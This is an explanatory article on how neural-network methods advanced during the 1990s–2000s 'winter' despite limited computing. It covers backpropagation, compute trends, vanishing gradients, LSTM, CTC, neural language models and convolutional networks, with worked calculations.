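# Algorithmic progress during the neural-network winter of the 1990s and 2000s

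## What was the neural-network winter, and how much computing did researchers have?

The neural-network winter was the period from the mid-1990s to about 2010 when most researchers in machine learning (the study of programs that improve from examples) turned away from neural networks. They preferred other approaches, notably kernel methods, which compare examples through a similarity function instead of learning layers of features. Small groups kept working on neural networks, mostly using ordinary workstations. They produced or refined several methods that later systems rely on, including long short-term memory, a network design for learning from long sequences, and convolutional networks, a design for images.

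After 2010, neural networks returned and came to dominate the field, supported by far more computing and data. Participants still disagree about how deep the winter was and who kept the research going. The period also bears on whether researchers can keep finding better algorithms when they have little computing to test them on.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review article for *Nature*, compare the weights to knobs that set how the machine turns an input into an output. In symbols, unit j computes

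z_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i, and then y_j = f(z_j),

where the x_i are the incoming numbers, the w_ij are the weights and f is the non-linear function. Without f, a stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum and the extra layers would add nothing. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels and the ten outputs are scores for the digits 0 to 9.

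Training begins with random weights, so the first scores are worthless. The program compares them with the right answer and computes an error, E. For every weight it then works out the gradient, which is how fast E would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w.

The step size η is the learning rate. If the gradient for some weight is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005. The program repeats this over many small batches of examples until the error stops falling. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent.

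The hard part is finding the gradient for a weight deep inside the network, because that weight affects the error only through every layer above it. Backpropagation solves this by starting at the output and working down. Once the program knows ∂E/∂z_k for each unit k in one layer, it gets the figure for a unit j in the layer below by adding up j's contributions to all of them:

∂E/∂z_j = f′(z_j) × Σ_k w_jk ∂E/∂z_k.

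The gradient for the weight between the two units is then y_j × ∂E/∂z_k. One pass up the network and one back down give the gradient for every weight.

All of this is the chain rule from school calculus. Schmidhuber (2022) stresses in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* that backpropagation is the efficient way to apply the rule to a large network, and that there are many inefficient ways. He credits Seppo Linnainmaa with first publishing it in 1970. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular and started the enthusiasm that lasted until the winter.

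### Training, experiments and algorithms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. One of the simpler networks in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) read digits from images 29 pixels square. It had 800 units between input and output, and about 680,000 weights. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP per weight per example, two to compute the network's output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. With 50,000 training images, one full pass through the data takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, and training requires many passes.

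Experimental compute is all the computing researchers use to try out ideas, including failed runs. The Microsoft team compared two ways of measuring error and several layer widths. They also tried several refinements that were common at the time, but dropped them because they did not help. The training compute of the network they finally reported does not include these experiments, though the team needed them to choose that network.

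Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods themselves, which gives better results from the same computing or the same results from less. Backpropagation is one such improvement. It calculates how each weight affects the error, using about as much computing as three sweeps per example. The obvious alternative, changing each weight slightly in turn and measuring the effect on the error, takes some 680,000 sweeps per example for the network above. Backpropagation's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing the old method needs to match the new one, is therefore more than 200,000. In this case the gain grows with the number of weights.

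### When the winter was, and how anyone knows

The leading conference for this work was Neural Information Processing Systems, or NIPS. Simard and his co-authors report that in 2000 its organizers pointed out that having "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance. The terms "support vector machines" (the best-known kernel method), "Bayesian networks" and "variational methods" correlated positively. This account is second-hand and gives no figure, and a correlation cannot show whether reviewers disliked the topic or stronger researchers had already moved to something else. Either explanation would mean that neural networks had low standing at the conference. Simard and his co-authors date the fall from favour to about 1998.

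Studies of vocabulary suggest a slightly earlier start. *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), an analysis of machine-learning papers from 1987 to 2018, finds that interest in neural networks declined as support vector machines caught on from the mid-1990s. *Clustering and Model Selection via Penalized Likelihood for Different-sized Categorical Data Vectors* (2017) groups NIPS papers from 1987 to 2015 by the words in them. Support vector machines peak in the late 1990s, as expected, but the topic of neural-network architecture declines steadily throughout, even after 2011, when neural networks had clearly revived. This is probably because the revival brought new terms, such as "deep learning". Since a change in vocabulary can look like a change in interest, these word counts are better evidence for when rival methods rose than for how far neural networks fell.

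The NIPS conference grew while neural networks lost their share of the field. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 1993 Venue Overview* lists 158 accepted papers, and its *NIPS 2003 Venue Overview* lists 198, out of 717 submissions.

Researchers' memories are gloomier. Yann LeCun, who built digit-reading networks at Bell Labs, the telephone company AT&T's research arm, describes a "black period" in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* (2021), when colleagues mocked and ignored neural networks. He stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, writing in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* (2016), puts the low point at about 2006, when it was hard to publish on the subject or even persuade graduate students to study it. The journalist Timothy Lee, who took a course in artificial intelligence at Princeton in the autumn of 2008, recalls in Understanding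 AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that neural networks seemed like a backwater. LeCun and Bengio have a stake in the story because the revival proved them right, but Lee, who had none, formed a similar impression.

Part of the scepticism was technical. According to LeCun and colleagues, researchers commonly believed that gradient descent would get stuck in a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small change reduces the error. This is rarely a problem in large networks. Bengio agrees and adds that the difficulty shrinks once a network is big enough. If so, limited computing power may have helped the mistaken belief persist, because few people could train a network large enough to refute it.

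Funding is harder to trace. The better-documented cuts were part of an earlier, separate event. For neural networks, the clearest record is of support that came late, when the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research used money from government and private donors to sponsor a programme led by Hinton at Toronto that included LeCun and Bengio. Bengio credits the programme with the advances that began in 2005.

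That event was the collapse of expert systems, programs that applied rules written down by human specialists. They had attracted heavy public and private investment in the 1980s. Oregon State University's *A Brief History of AI* dates the slump from the late 1980s to the early or mid-1990s. By then companies had found that rule-based systems scaled badly, could not adapt and cost too much to maintain, and the American defence research agency DARPA had cut its funding. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, reports that attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a floor around 1999. Neural networks were rising while expert systems fell, so the drop in attendance mostly reflects something other than the neural-network winter. In 1994 Haigh, then a student at Manchester, interviewed the head of the university's AI group, who named neural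 networks as the most recent of the field's three "islands of success". Haigh writes that computer scientists of the mid-1990s saw them as new and exciting.

Work on neural networks continued after they fell out of fashion. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR built Bell Labs' digit recognition into its commercial check-reading machines. Lee quotes the journalist Cade Metz's estimate that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10 percent of all checks deposited in the United States. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, gave a long account of such networks, though it appeared during LeCun's own years away from the subject. Groups in Toronto, Montreal, New York and Lugano kept producing new designs. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the Lugano group, objects strongly to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's description of convolutional networks before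 2012 as "forsaken". In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* he points to a traffic-sign contest in 2011, where a convolutional network made half as many errors as people did. He is an interested party too, as he admits in his history. But the contest took place at the very end of the period, so it is stronger evidence against a late date for the winter's end than against the winter itself.

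Speech recognition is the most informative exception. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes two efforts in the field as heroic. Robinson ran speech networks on transputers, which are processors designed to be wired together in parallel, and Morgan and his colleagues used signal-processing chips. Both efforts showed that neural networks could compete with the best existing methods for matching sounds to parts of words, given enough processing power. For that task at least, a shortage of computing held networks back more than a lack of ideas.

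The period when neural networks were out of fashion can therefore fairly be dated from roughly the mid-1990s to 2010. Judged by new research results, the winter ended in 2006, when Hinton's and Bengio's circle began to train deeper networks, but the rest of the field didn't change its opinion until 2012.

### Scarce, but growing

A research workstation of the early 1990s had one processor, running at some tens of megahertz, and typically some tens of megabytes of memory. The standard collection of digit images from later in the decade has 60,000 training examples of 28 by 28 pixels. At one byte per pixel, these take up 47 megabytes, enough to fill the memory of such a workstation. A network with 680,000 weights, stored at four bytes each, takes up less than 3 megabytes.

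Time was the tighter limit. Suppose the workstation sustained 10 million FLOP per second, a round figure for the early 1990s. One pass through the 50,000 images would take nearly six hours, and a hundred passes would take more than three weeks. A researcher could tolerate that wait for a single training run, but comparing twenty versions of the network one after another would take about sixteen months.

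Machines improved quickly, though. Simard and his co-authors compared their results with similar experiments from eight years earlier and noted that hardware had become about 30 times faster (1.5 orders of magnitude), which made hundreds of passes through the data practical. At that speed, the sixteen months of comparisons would take about two weeks.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of more than 100 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and fitted a trend line to each era. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, with a plausible range of 17 to 29 months. At that rate, it would have grown about 2,500-fold from 1990 to 2010, with a range of roughly 300-fold to 18,000-fold.

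| Doubling time | Doublings in 240 months | Growth, 1990 to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 months | 8.3 | about 300-fold |
| 21.3 months | 11.3 | about 2,500-fold |
| 17 months | 14.1 | about 18,000-fold |

The range is wide because the pre-2010 line is based on only 19 systems, spread over nearly six decades. The line also assumes that training compute grew at the same rate in the winter years as in the 1960s. The Microsoft remark is a rough check from a separate source. A 30-fold gain in eight years is about five doublings in 96 months, or one every 19 months, which is well within the range. The remark is about the speed of machines rather than the size of training runs, but the two seem to have grown together before 2010. The trend in training compute over that period roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two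 years, so a laboratory could have kept pace just by replacing its computers.

Training compute had been growing by about half each year, but after 2010 it more than quadrupled each year. Sevilla and colleagues find that it doubled every 5.7 months up to 2022, excluding a separate group of very large models. At that rate, it matched the winter's whole 2,500-fold increase in under five and a half years and grew about 40 million-fold over the twelve years to 2022. Chips alone did not improve that fast, but researchers also moved to graphics processors, and companies with large budgets began to train their own models.

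Computing grew throughout the two decades of the winter, and its growth was slow only compared with what followed, so the period does not show what happens to research when computing stands still. The estimates cover only training compute. Nobody has a comparable series for experimental compute, which depended on how many people were working on networks and how many machines each of them could use for a month.

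For each advance of the period, we can ask whether researchers needed more computing to discover it or only to make it useful. Discovering a method may take more computing because the idea needs hundreds of trials to get right or shows no advantage in a small network. Or researchers may discover a method on a slow machine but need faster machines to make it worth using, as with the speech networks. Scarce computing can also lead researchers to invent methods. Simard and his co-authors suspected that some of the specialized tricks of the 1990s existed only because computers were slow.

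## How did small networks learn from long sequences and text?

The digit-reading networks described above take in a whole image at once, but speech, handwriting and text arrive in order, and the meaning of one part may depend on a much earlier part. A recurrent network feeds the outputs of its units back in as inputs at the next time step, which lets it retain information about earlier inputs. In principle it can retain a detail for any number of steps, but the training methods of about 1990 could fail when as few as ten steps separated the detail from the point where it was needed.

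Sepp Hochreiter, then a student at the Technical University of Munich, worked out the reason in 1991. Six years later he and his former supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published a remedy, long short-term memory (LSTM).

### Why the error signal vanishes

Backpropagation through time trains a recurrent network by making one copy of it for each time step and treating the copies as the layers of a deep network. A sequence of 100 steps becomes a network of 100 layers, all sharing the same weights. Ordinary backpropagation then runs from the last layer to the first.

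Consider a single unit that feeds back into itself through a weight w. Write δ(t) for the error signal at step t, meaning how strongly the error depends on the unit's total input at that step. By the chain rule, the signal one step earlier is

δ(t−1) = f′(z(t−1)) × w × δ(t),

where f′ is the slope of the unit's non-linear function. Going back q steps multiplies the signal by q such factors, one for each step.

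Most networks of the time used the logistic function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is f(z) × (1 − f(z)), which has a maximum of 0.25 when the output is 0.5. If w is 1, each step back therefore keeps at most a quarter of the signal. After ten steps, at most 0.25^10 remains, which is less than one millionth, and after 100 steps, less than 10^−60 remains.

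The networks in Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, started in a worse position. Their units mostly gave outputs between 0.2 and 0.8, where the slope averages 0.22, and their initial weights averaged 0.1 in size. Each step therefore multiplied the signal by 0.022, so after ten steps along any one path, about 3 × 10^−17 of it remained.

In a full network, the error can pass through any unit at each step, so it has many paths. Their contributions differ in sign, so adding units need not strengthen the total. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, give a bound that covers all the paths together. In a network of n logistic units, the error must shrink exponentially if every weight is smaller than 4/n. For ten units the limit is 0.4, well above Hochreiter's initial weights.

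Larger weights do not solve the problem. If the product of weight and slope stays above 1, the signal grows exponentially instead, and the weights swing wildly. With logistic units, a large weight also tends to push the output close to 0 or 1, where the curve is almost flat. The slope then falls faster than the weight rises. A higher learning rate does not help either, since it magnifies the influence of recent and distant inputs equally.

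The gradient vanishes because, as Hochreiter points out, an input from long ago usually has very little effect on the present state of a network with randomly chosen weights. Backpropagation measures that small effect correctly, and so barely adjusts the weights towards storing the input.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, reached much the same conclusion by treating the state of the whole network as one vector. The influence of an early state on a later one is then a product of matrices, one per time step, as *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies* sets out. The 1994 analysis also showed a trade-off between storing information reliably and learning by gradient descent. A network must damp small disturbances to keep noise from wiping out a memory, but this also damps the effect of small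 changes in earlier states, which is what the gradient measures.

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, calls the 1994 results essentially identical to Hochreiter's earlier ones and complains that Bengio kept citing only the 1994 paper. The dates support his claim that Hochreiter was first.

The derivation needed no computer, but the experiments in the thesis did. Hochreiter writes that a shortage of computing time kept him from comparing algorithms as fully as he wanted. He ran the experiments on Sun SPARCstations, which were common research workstations at the time, and some runs took up to a week because other jobs had priority.

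### Building the LSTM cell

The thesis proposed two ways around the problem. The first was to shorten the sequence by dropping any input that a network could predict, which brings the important events closer together. Schmidhuber developed this idea into a system of two networks, the neural sequence chunker. The second, which led to LSTM, was to build units through which the error could flow back unchanged.

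For the error to stay constant, the factor f′(z) × w must equal 1 for every value of z. Only a straight line has the same slope everywhere, so f has to be linear, and the simplest choice is f(z) = z with w fixed at 1. Such a unit keeps its value from one step to the next, and an error signal passing back through it keeps its size. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber named this loop the constant error carrousel.

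The loop alone is not enough, because the unit also has to receive information and pass it on. If the unit must store the first symbol of a sequence and ignore the next hundred, the same incoming weight has to let the first symbol in and keep the others out, so it receives conflicting updates during training. The outgoing weight has a similar conflict because it must deliver the stored value at the right moment and keep it from disturbing the rest of the network before then.

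LSTM resolves both conflicts with gates. A gate is a logistic unit whose output, between 0 and 1, multiplies another signal. The input gate i controls what enters the cell and the output gate o controls what leaves it:

i(t) = σ(Σ_u w_iu y_u(t−1))

o(t) = σ(Σ_u w_ou y_u(t−1))

s(t) = s(t−1) + i(t) × g(z(t)), with s(0) = 0

y(t) = o(t) × h(s(t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, s is the cell's stored state, y is its output and z is the weighted sum of the signals arriving at it. The y_u are the signals from the network's inputs and its other units. The functions g and h are S-shaped curves, and in most of the experiments g ranges from −2 to 2 and h from −1 to 1.

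Suppose a cell must record that a sequence began with an X. When the X arrives, the input gate opens to 0.9 and g(z) is 1.5, so the state becomes 1.35. For the next 100 steps the gate stays at 0.001. Each step can then change the state by at most 0.002, so the state drifts by no more than 0.2 in total and still records the X. The output gate stays nearly shut until the end of the sequence, when it opens and the rest of the network can use the stored value.

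The error signal travels the same route in reverse. It shrinks once when it enters the cell through the output gate and again when it leaves through the input side. In between, it is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step from s(t) to s(t−1), so the total shrinkage is the same over ten steps or a thousand.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber truncated the gradient to guarantee that factor. An error that reaches the gates or the cell's input adjusts the weights there but goes no further back in time. Otherwise it could leave the cell and re-enter through other units, and the flow would no longer be constant. They ran a few experiments with the full gradient and found no significant difference, because errors outside the cells vanish quickly.

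Truncation also reduces the computation LSTM needs. The number of operations per time step grows in proportion to the number of weights, as in backpropagation through time. Real-time recurrent learning, an older method that updates the gradient as the sequence goes along, takes on the order of n^4 operations per step for n fully connected units. With ten units, that is about 10,000 operations, compared with about 100 for a method that scales with the number of weights. LSTM's memory needs don't depend on the length of the sequence either, whereas backpropagation through time has to store a record of every past step. But LSTM needs a larger network, because a cell with two gates replaces each ordinary unit, which can multiply the number of weights by up to nine.

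### The 1997 experiments

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the design on artificial sequences, starting with a standard benchmark called the embedded Reber grammar. A small random process generates strings from seven symbols, and the network reads each string one symbol at a time and predicts which symbols may come next. Most predictions depend on the few symbols just read, but the second-to-last symbol of a string always repeats the second one, which can be as few as nine steps earlier. The LSTM networks had 264 or 276 weights and trained on 256 strings.

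LSTM solved the task in all but two of 150 runs. It needed between about 8,400 and 39,700 string presentations on average, depending on the settings. Recurrent cascade-correlation, a method that adds units during training, succeeded half the time and needed 182,000. The Elman network, a simpler recurrent design, had not succeeded after 200,000. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber took the figures for the other two methods from other researchers' papers, so the comparison is not controlled, though the margin is wide.

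The second task isolated the time gap. It used only two training sequences, identical except that one began and ended with x and the other with y. To predict the last symbol, the network had to store the first one while it read everything in between. This time they ran all the methods themselves, with 18 trials for each setting.

| Method | Delay in steps | Weights | Successful runs | Sequences needed |
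|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 36 | 22–78% | 254,000–1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 144 | 0% | over 5 million |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 10,404 | 0% | over 5 million |
| Neural sequence chunker | 100 | 10,506 | 33% | 32,400 |
| LSTM | 100 | 10,504 | 100% | 5,040 |

They stopped each run after 5 million sequences because of "limited computation time". By the rule of six FLOP per weight per step, an LSTM run that solved the task took about 3 × 10^10 FLOP, or just under an hour at the 10 million FLOP per second assumed earlier for a workstation. A failed run that reached the limit would have taken about five weeks. Both figures are too high, since all but one of the network's inputs are zero at any step, but the ratio of about a thousand to one is sound. Failed runs of the old methods used most of the computing in this comparison.

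Training stopped at the cut-off, so it is not known whether backpropagation through time would eventually have succeeded. In theory this is very unlikely, because the signal it needs is dozens of orders of magnitude too small. LSTM's compute-equivalent gain on this task is therefore at least about a thousand, with no known upper limit. The gain depends heavily on the length of the gap, since real-time recurrent learning could still handle a gap of four steps.

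The chunker did fairly well because the symbols in the middle always came in the same order, so it could predict them and leave them out. When Hochreiter and Schmidhuber replaced those middle symbols with random ones, the chunker failed completely, but LSTM still succeeded every time, after an average of 5,680 sequences.

They then stretched the gap to 1,000 steps, again filled with random distractors. A network with two memory cells and 6,064 weights needed 49,000 sequences to learn the task. A network with 364 weights had needed 30,000 for a gap of 50 steps, so a gap twenty times longer required only about 1.6 times as many. Reducing the number of different distractors from 1,000 to 50 meant the network needed 203,000 sequences, because each distractor appeared more often. By the same rule of thumb, the 49,000-sequence run comes to about 2 × 10^12 FLOP, or two days on the workstation.

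In another test, the network had to add two marked numbers from a long sequence and give the sum at the end. With sequences of at least 1,000 steps, a network with 93 weights learned this after 853,000 examples on average and then got about one of 2,560 test sequences wrong. This showed that a cell could store a precise quantity as well as a yes-or-no fact.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also found that several published tests of long-term memory were so easy that random guessing, which meant choosing weights at random until the network worked, solved them faster than any of the proposed algorithms. On one of these tests, from Bengio's 1994 work, guessing also beat LSTM. They designed most of their own tasks to need many weights or very precise ones, which rules out guessing.

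LSTM had limits too. The truncated version struggled when neither of two distant inputs was useful without the other, because storing only one did not reduce the error. It also could not count time steps precisely enough to tell 99 from 100. The experiments used only synthetic data, leaving speech and music for future work. They showed that a small network could learn across very long gaps, but did not test whether this would help with a practical problem.

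### Forgetting, alignment and handwriting

Real data often has no clear beginning or end, which was the first obstacle outside the laboratory. In the 1997 experiments, the program reset the network after each sequence. Without a reset, the stored state keeps growing until h(s) is stuck near its limit and new information makes no visible difference.

Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, joined the benchmark sequences into continuous streams and found that standard LSTM failed on them, as did the other recurrent methods. They added a third gate, the forget gate f(t), which multiplies the old state:

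s(t) = f(t) × s(t−1) + i(t) × g(z(t)).

When f is 1, the cell behaves as before, and when f is 0, it erases its contents. The network learns from the data when to keep the contents and when to erase them. The error signal is now also multiplied by f at each step, so it can shrink, and some of the original problem returns. A gate held at 0.99 keeps 37 percent of the signal over 100 steps, while one held at 0.9 keeps less than 0.003 percent. But the network can learn to control this decay, and with forget gates LSTM solved the continuous tasks easily. This version became the standard.

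A modern re-run, cybertronai's *continual-embedded-reber*, shows roughly how little computing the comparison takes. It used twelve memory cells instead of the original eight, and a newer training procedure. With a forget gate, the network got the long-range symbol right 99.7 percent of the time on average over five runs. Without one it scored 55 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Training took about seven seconds on a laptop. The network has about 1,000 weights and read some 150,000 symbols, so training took roughly 10^9 FLOP, which would have taken under two minutes on the early-1990s workstation. This figure excludes the failed attempts Gers and his co-authors made before finding the idea, but each attempt would have taken little computing.

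The second obstacle was alignment. In handwriting recognition, each training example pairs a pen trace or a scanned line with the words it contains. The boundaries between letters are unmarked, and marking them by hand would be slow. In 2006, Alex Graves and colleagues introduced connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which removes the need to mark them.

At every time step the network gives a probability to each letter and to an extra "blank" symbol. A path is one choice of symbol per step. To read a path, the program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so both "c-aat" and "cca-t" become "cat". The probability of a path is the product of its step probabilities, and the probability of the word is the sum over all the paths that reduce to it:

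P(word) = Σ_paths Π_t p_t(symbol at step t).

Training raises this sum without specifying where the letters are. There are 28 such paths for "cat" over five steps and about 1.4 billion over 100 steps, far too many to add up one by one. But many paths share their beginnings, so the program can add them up using a table with one row per time step and one column for each letter and each possible blank before, between and after the letters. For "cat" over 100 steps, the table has 700 entries. The result is exact, and computing it takes negligible time compared with running the network.

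Schmidhuber's group applied LSTM to speech in 2004 and published a two-way version in 2005, which reads each sequence both forwards and backwards. According to Schmidhuber, Graves's LSTM networks, trained with CTC, won three contests in connected French, Farsi and Arabic handwriting at the 2009 International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition, and were the first recurrent networks to win international competitions. Schmidhuber headed the winning laboratory, but outsiders ran the contests, so the wins are better evidence than results on a benchmark that researchers set for themselves.

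In a talk published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber attributes the timing to cheaper computing. He says the price of computing falls tenfold every five years and was low enough by 2009 for Graves to win. At that rate, computing became about 250 times cheaper between 1997 and 2009. This explains only part of the twelve-year delay, because the winning system also depended on CTC, which did not exist until 2006. By 2009, the standard LSTM also had a forget gate, which the 1997 design lacked.

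### Predicting words

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, which helps a speech recognizer choose between words that sound alike. The standard method around 2000 was the n-gram model, which counts how often each word follows a particular short run of words, usually two, in a large collection of text.

Counting word combinations is a poor way to estimate their probabilities because most never occur in the training text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^50 possible ten-word sequences. An n-gram model uses the counts of shorter sequences when a combination is new, but it treats every word as unrelated to every other. It therefore can't use "the cat is walking in the bedroom" to help predict a similar sentence about a dog running in a room.

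Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, dealt with this by giving each word a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers that the network learns during training. The model is not recurrent. It looks up the vectors of the previous few words, joins them into one long list x, and computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx).

H and d turn the word vectors into a layer of hidden units, tanh is an S-shaped function, and U and b turn the hidden units into scores. W is an optional direct link from the word vectors to the scores. A final step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

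P(next word = i) = e^(y_i) / Σ_j e^(y_j).

Training uses backpropagation to adjust both the weights and the word vectors to raise the probability of the word that came next. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", receive similar adjustments and end up with similar vectors. Because the network is a smooth function of these vectors, training on a sentence about a cat also raises the probability of many similar sentences about dogs.

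The usual measure of a language model is its perplexity, and lower is better. Perplexity is the geometric mean of one divided by the probability the model gave to each actual word. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 100 words, including the actual one, would have a perplexity of 100.

On the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of English texts with 800,000 words for training, the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 312, 24 percent higher than the best neural model's 252. The neural result came from averaging the network's predictions with those of a simple three-word model. Without averaging, the same network scored 276, and the n-gram figure was 13 percent higher. Averaging helped so much because the two kinds of model made different mistakes. The network also made better use of context, as increasing it from two previous words to four lowered perplexity from 293 to 279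 in otherwise identical networks but barely changed the n-gram models' results.

The larger test used 14 million words of Associated Press news. The neural model, again averaged with a three-word model, reached a perplexity of 109, compared with 117 for the best n-gram model. Bengio and colleagues put the difference at about 8 percent. The gap may have been smaller in this test because n-gram models benefit more from extra text, which contains more of the word combinations they need. But more training might have widened it, since the network had gone through the news text only five times and showed no sign of overfitting, which is when a model starts to memorize its examples and does worse on new ones.

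Those five passes took about three weeks on 40 processors. The Montreal group used a cluster of 64 Athlon chips running at 1.2 gigahertz, connected by a fast network. An n-gram model can look up a single probability in a table, but the neural model has to score all 17,964 words in its vocabulary to compute the probability of any one of them. This step accounted for 99.7 percent of the arithmetic, so the group divided the vocabulary among the processors. Communication between them took only a fifteenth of the running time.

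The news model had about 12 million adjustable numbers, some 10 million of them in the scoring step. By the six-FLOP rule, the run took about 4 × 10^15 FLOP, more than 2,000 times as much as the LSTM run with a 1,000-step gap. The early-1990s workstation would have needed about thirteen years to complete it. The idea could be tried on modest machines, but showing that it worked on a large body of text required a cluster that few groups had ten years earlier.

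Bengio and colleagues did most of their experimenting on a smaller scale. They reported ten variants on the Brown corpus and only one on the news text, and they chose the initial learning rate after a few trials on a tiny data set. Because the large run took so much computing, they also looked for faster algorithms. Bengio and Jean-Sébastien Senécal developed a method that estimates the gradient from a sample of words instead of the whole vocabulary, which made training a closely related model 100 times faster. Another proposal was to arrange the words in a tree, so that the model reaches a word through a short series of choices between branches. For a vocabulary of this size, that could cut the computing by a factor of more than a thousand.

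### Recurrent networks today

The 2003 model took only the last few words as input. LSTM had no fixed window, and after 2010 it became a standard tool for speech recognition and translation. From 2017 the Transformer, a design that links each word directly to all the earlier ones, replaced it in most language systems, partly because it makes fuller use of a graphics processor. A Transformer can process every position of a training text at the same time, while an LSTM has to process a sequence in order because its gates depend on the outputs of the previous step.

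Recurrent networks keep one advantage over Transformers. Their stored state has a fixed size, so producing the next word takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, whereas a Transformer needs more as the text grows. In 2024, Hochreiter and colleagues introduced xLSTM, which tried to combine this advantage with the Transformer's parallel training. One of its two kinds of cell stores a matrix instead of a single number, and can be trained in parallel because its gates don't depend on the previous step's outputs. In 2025 they released an xLSTM language model with 7 billion weights, more than 25 million times as many as the networks that learned the Reber grammar.

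## How did convolutional networks come to read handwriting on 1990s computers?

The difficulty with images is that the same shape can appear in different places. In a fully connected network, every pixel has its own weight to every unit in the next layer, so learning to detect a stroke in one corner does not help the network detect it in another. Such a network also makes no use of which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way.

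Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights across the image. Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained one to read zip codes in 1989, and by 1996 American banks were using a larger version to read checks.

### From the neocognitron to convolution

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described the forerunner of these networks. Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked in the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, based his design on the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's findings about the visual systems of animals. The network alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. Each S-cell detects a feature, such as a line at a certain angle, in a small patch of the image. S-cells are grouped into planes, and all the S-cells in a plane apply the same weights to different patches. Each C-cell takes its input from a small group of S-cells in one plane and responds strongly if any of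 them does, so its response changes little when the image shifts slightly.

Fukushima's training procedure used no labels. For each image, the program chose some of the S-cells that responded most strongly, at most one per plane. It strengthened their active connections and copied each change to the rest of the plane. After many repetitions, each training pattern triggered its own cell in the last layer, wherever the pattern appeared in the image. But the procedure had no error signal to favour features that distinguish a 4 from a 9. The Bell Labs group kept the alternating layers and shared weights, but trained the network by backpropagation on labelled examples.

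In a convolutional layer, the shared weights form a small grid called a filter. The program places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats. For a 5-by-5 filter w with a constant b (the bias), the output at row r and column c is

y(r,c) = f(b + Σ_i Σ_j w(i,j) × x(r+i, c+j)), with i and j running from 0 to 4.

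The grid of outputs is a feature map. If the digit moves two pixels to the right, the pattern in the map does too.

Sharing weights greatly reduced how many numbers the first layer of LeNet-5, the network that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, had to learn. The layer applies six filters of 5 by 5 pixels to an input of 32 by 32 pixels. Each filter fits in 28 × 28 = 784 positions, with one unit for each position, so the layer has 6 × 784 = 4,704 units. Each unit has 25 connections to pixels and one to the bias, which makes 4,704 × 26 = 122,304 connections. But the 784 units for each filter use the same 26 numbers, so the layer has only 6 × 26 = 156 numbers to learn.

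| Wiring of the first layer | Connections | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit connects to every pixel | 4,821,600 | 4,821,600 |
| Each unit connects to a 5-by-5 patch with its own weights | 122,304 | 122,304 |
| Each unit connects to a 5-by-5 patch with shared weights | 122,304 | 156 |

Using small patches cuts both the arithmetic and the number of weights about 40-fold. Sharing weights then cuts their number another 784-fold but leaves the arithmetic unchanged, because the program still carries out every multiplication. For these networks, the rule of six FLOP per weight therefore becomes six FLOP per connection. The only change to backpropagation is to add up the gradients of all the connections that share a weight.

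A network with fewer numbers to learn needs fewer examples. LeCun and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which the gap between the error on new images and the error on training images follows roughly

gap = k × (h/P)^α,

where P is the number of training examples, h is the capacity of the network (loosely, how many different patterns it could fit), k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. Halving the capacity narrows the gap as much as doubling the number of examples. If a network has too little capacity, though, it can't fit even the training images. Weight sharing reduces capacity mainly by ruling out solutions that treat the same stroke differently in different places, which a digit reader does not need.

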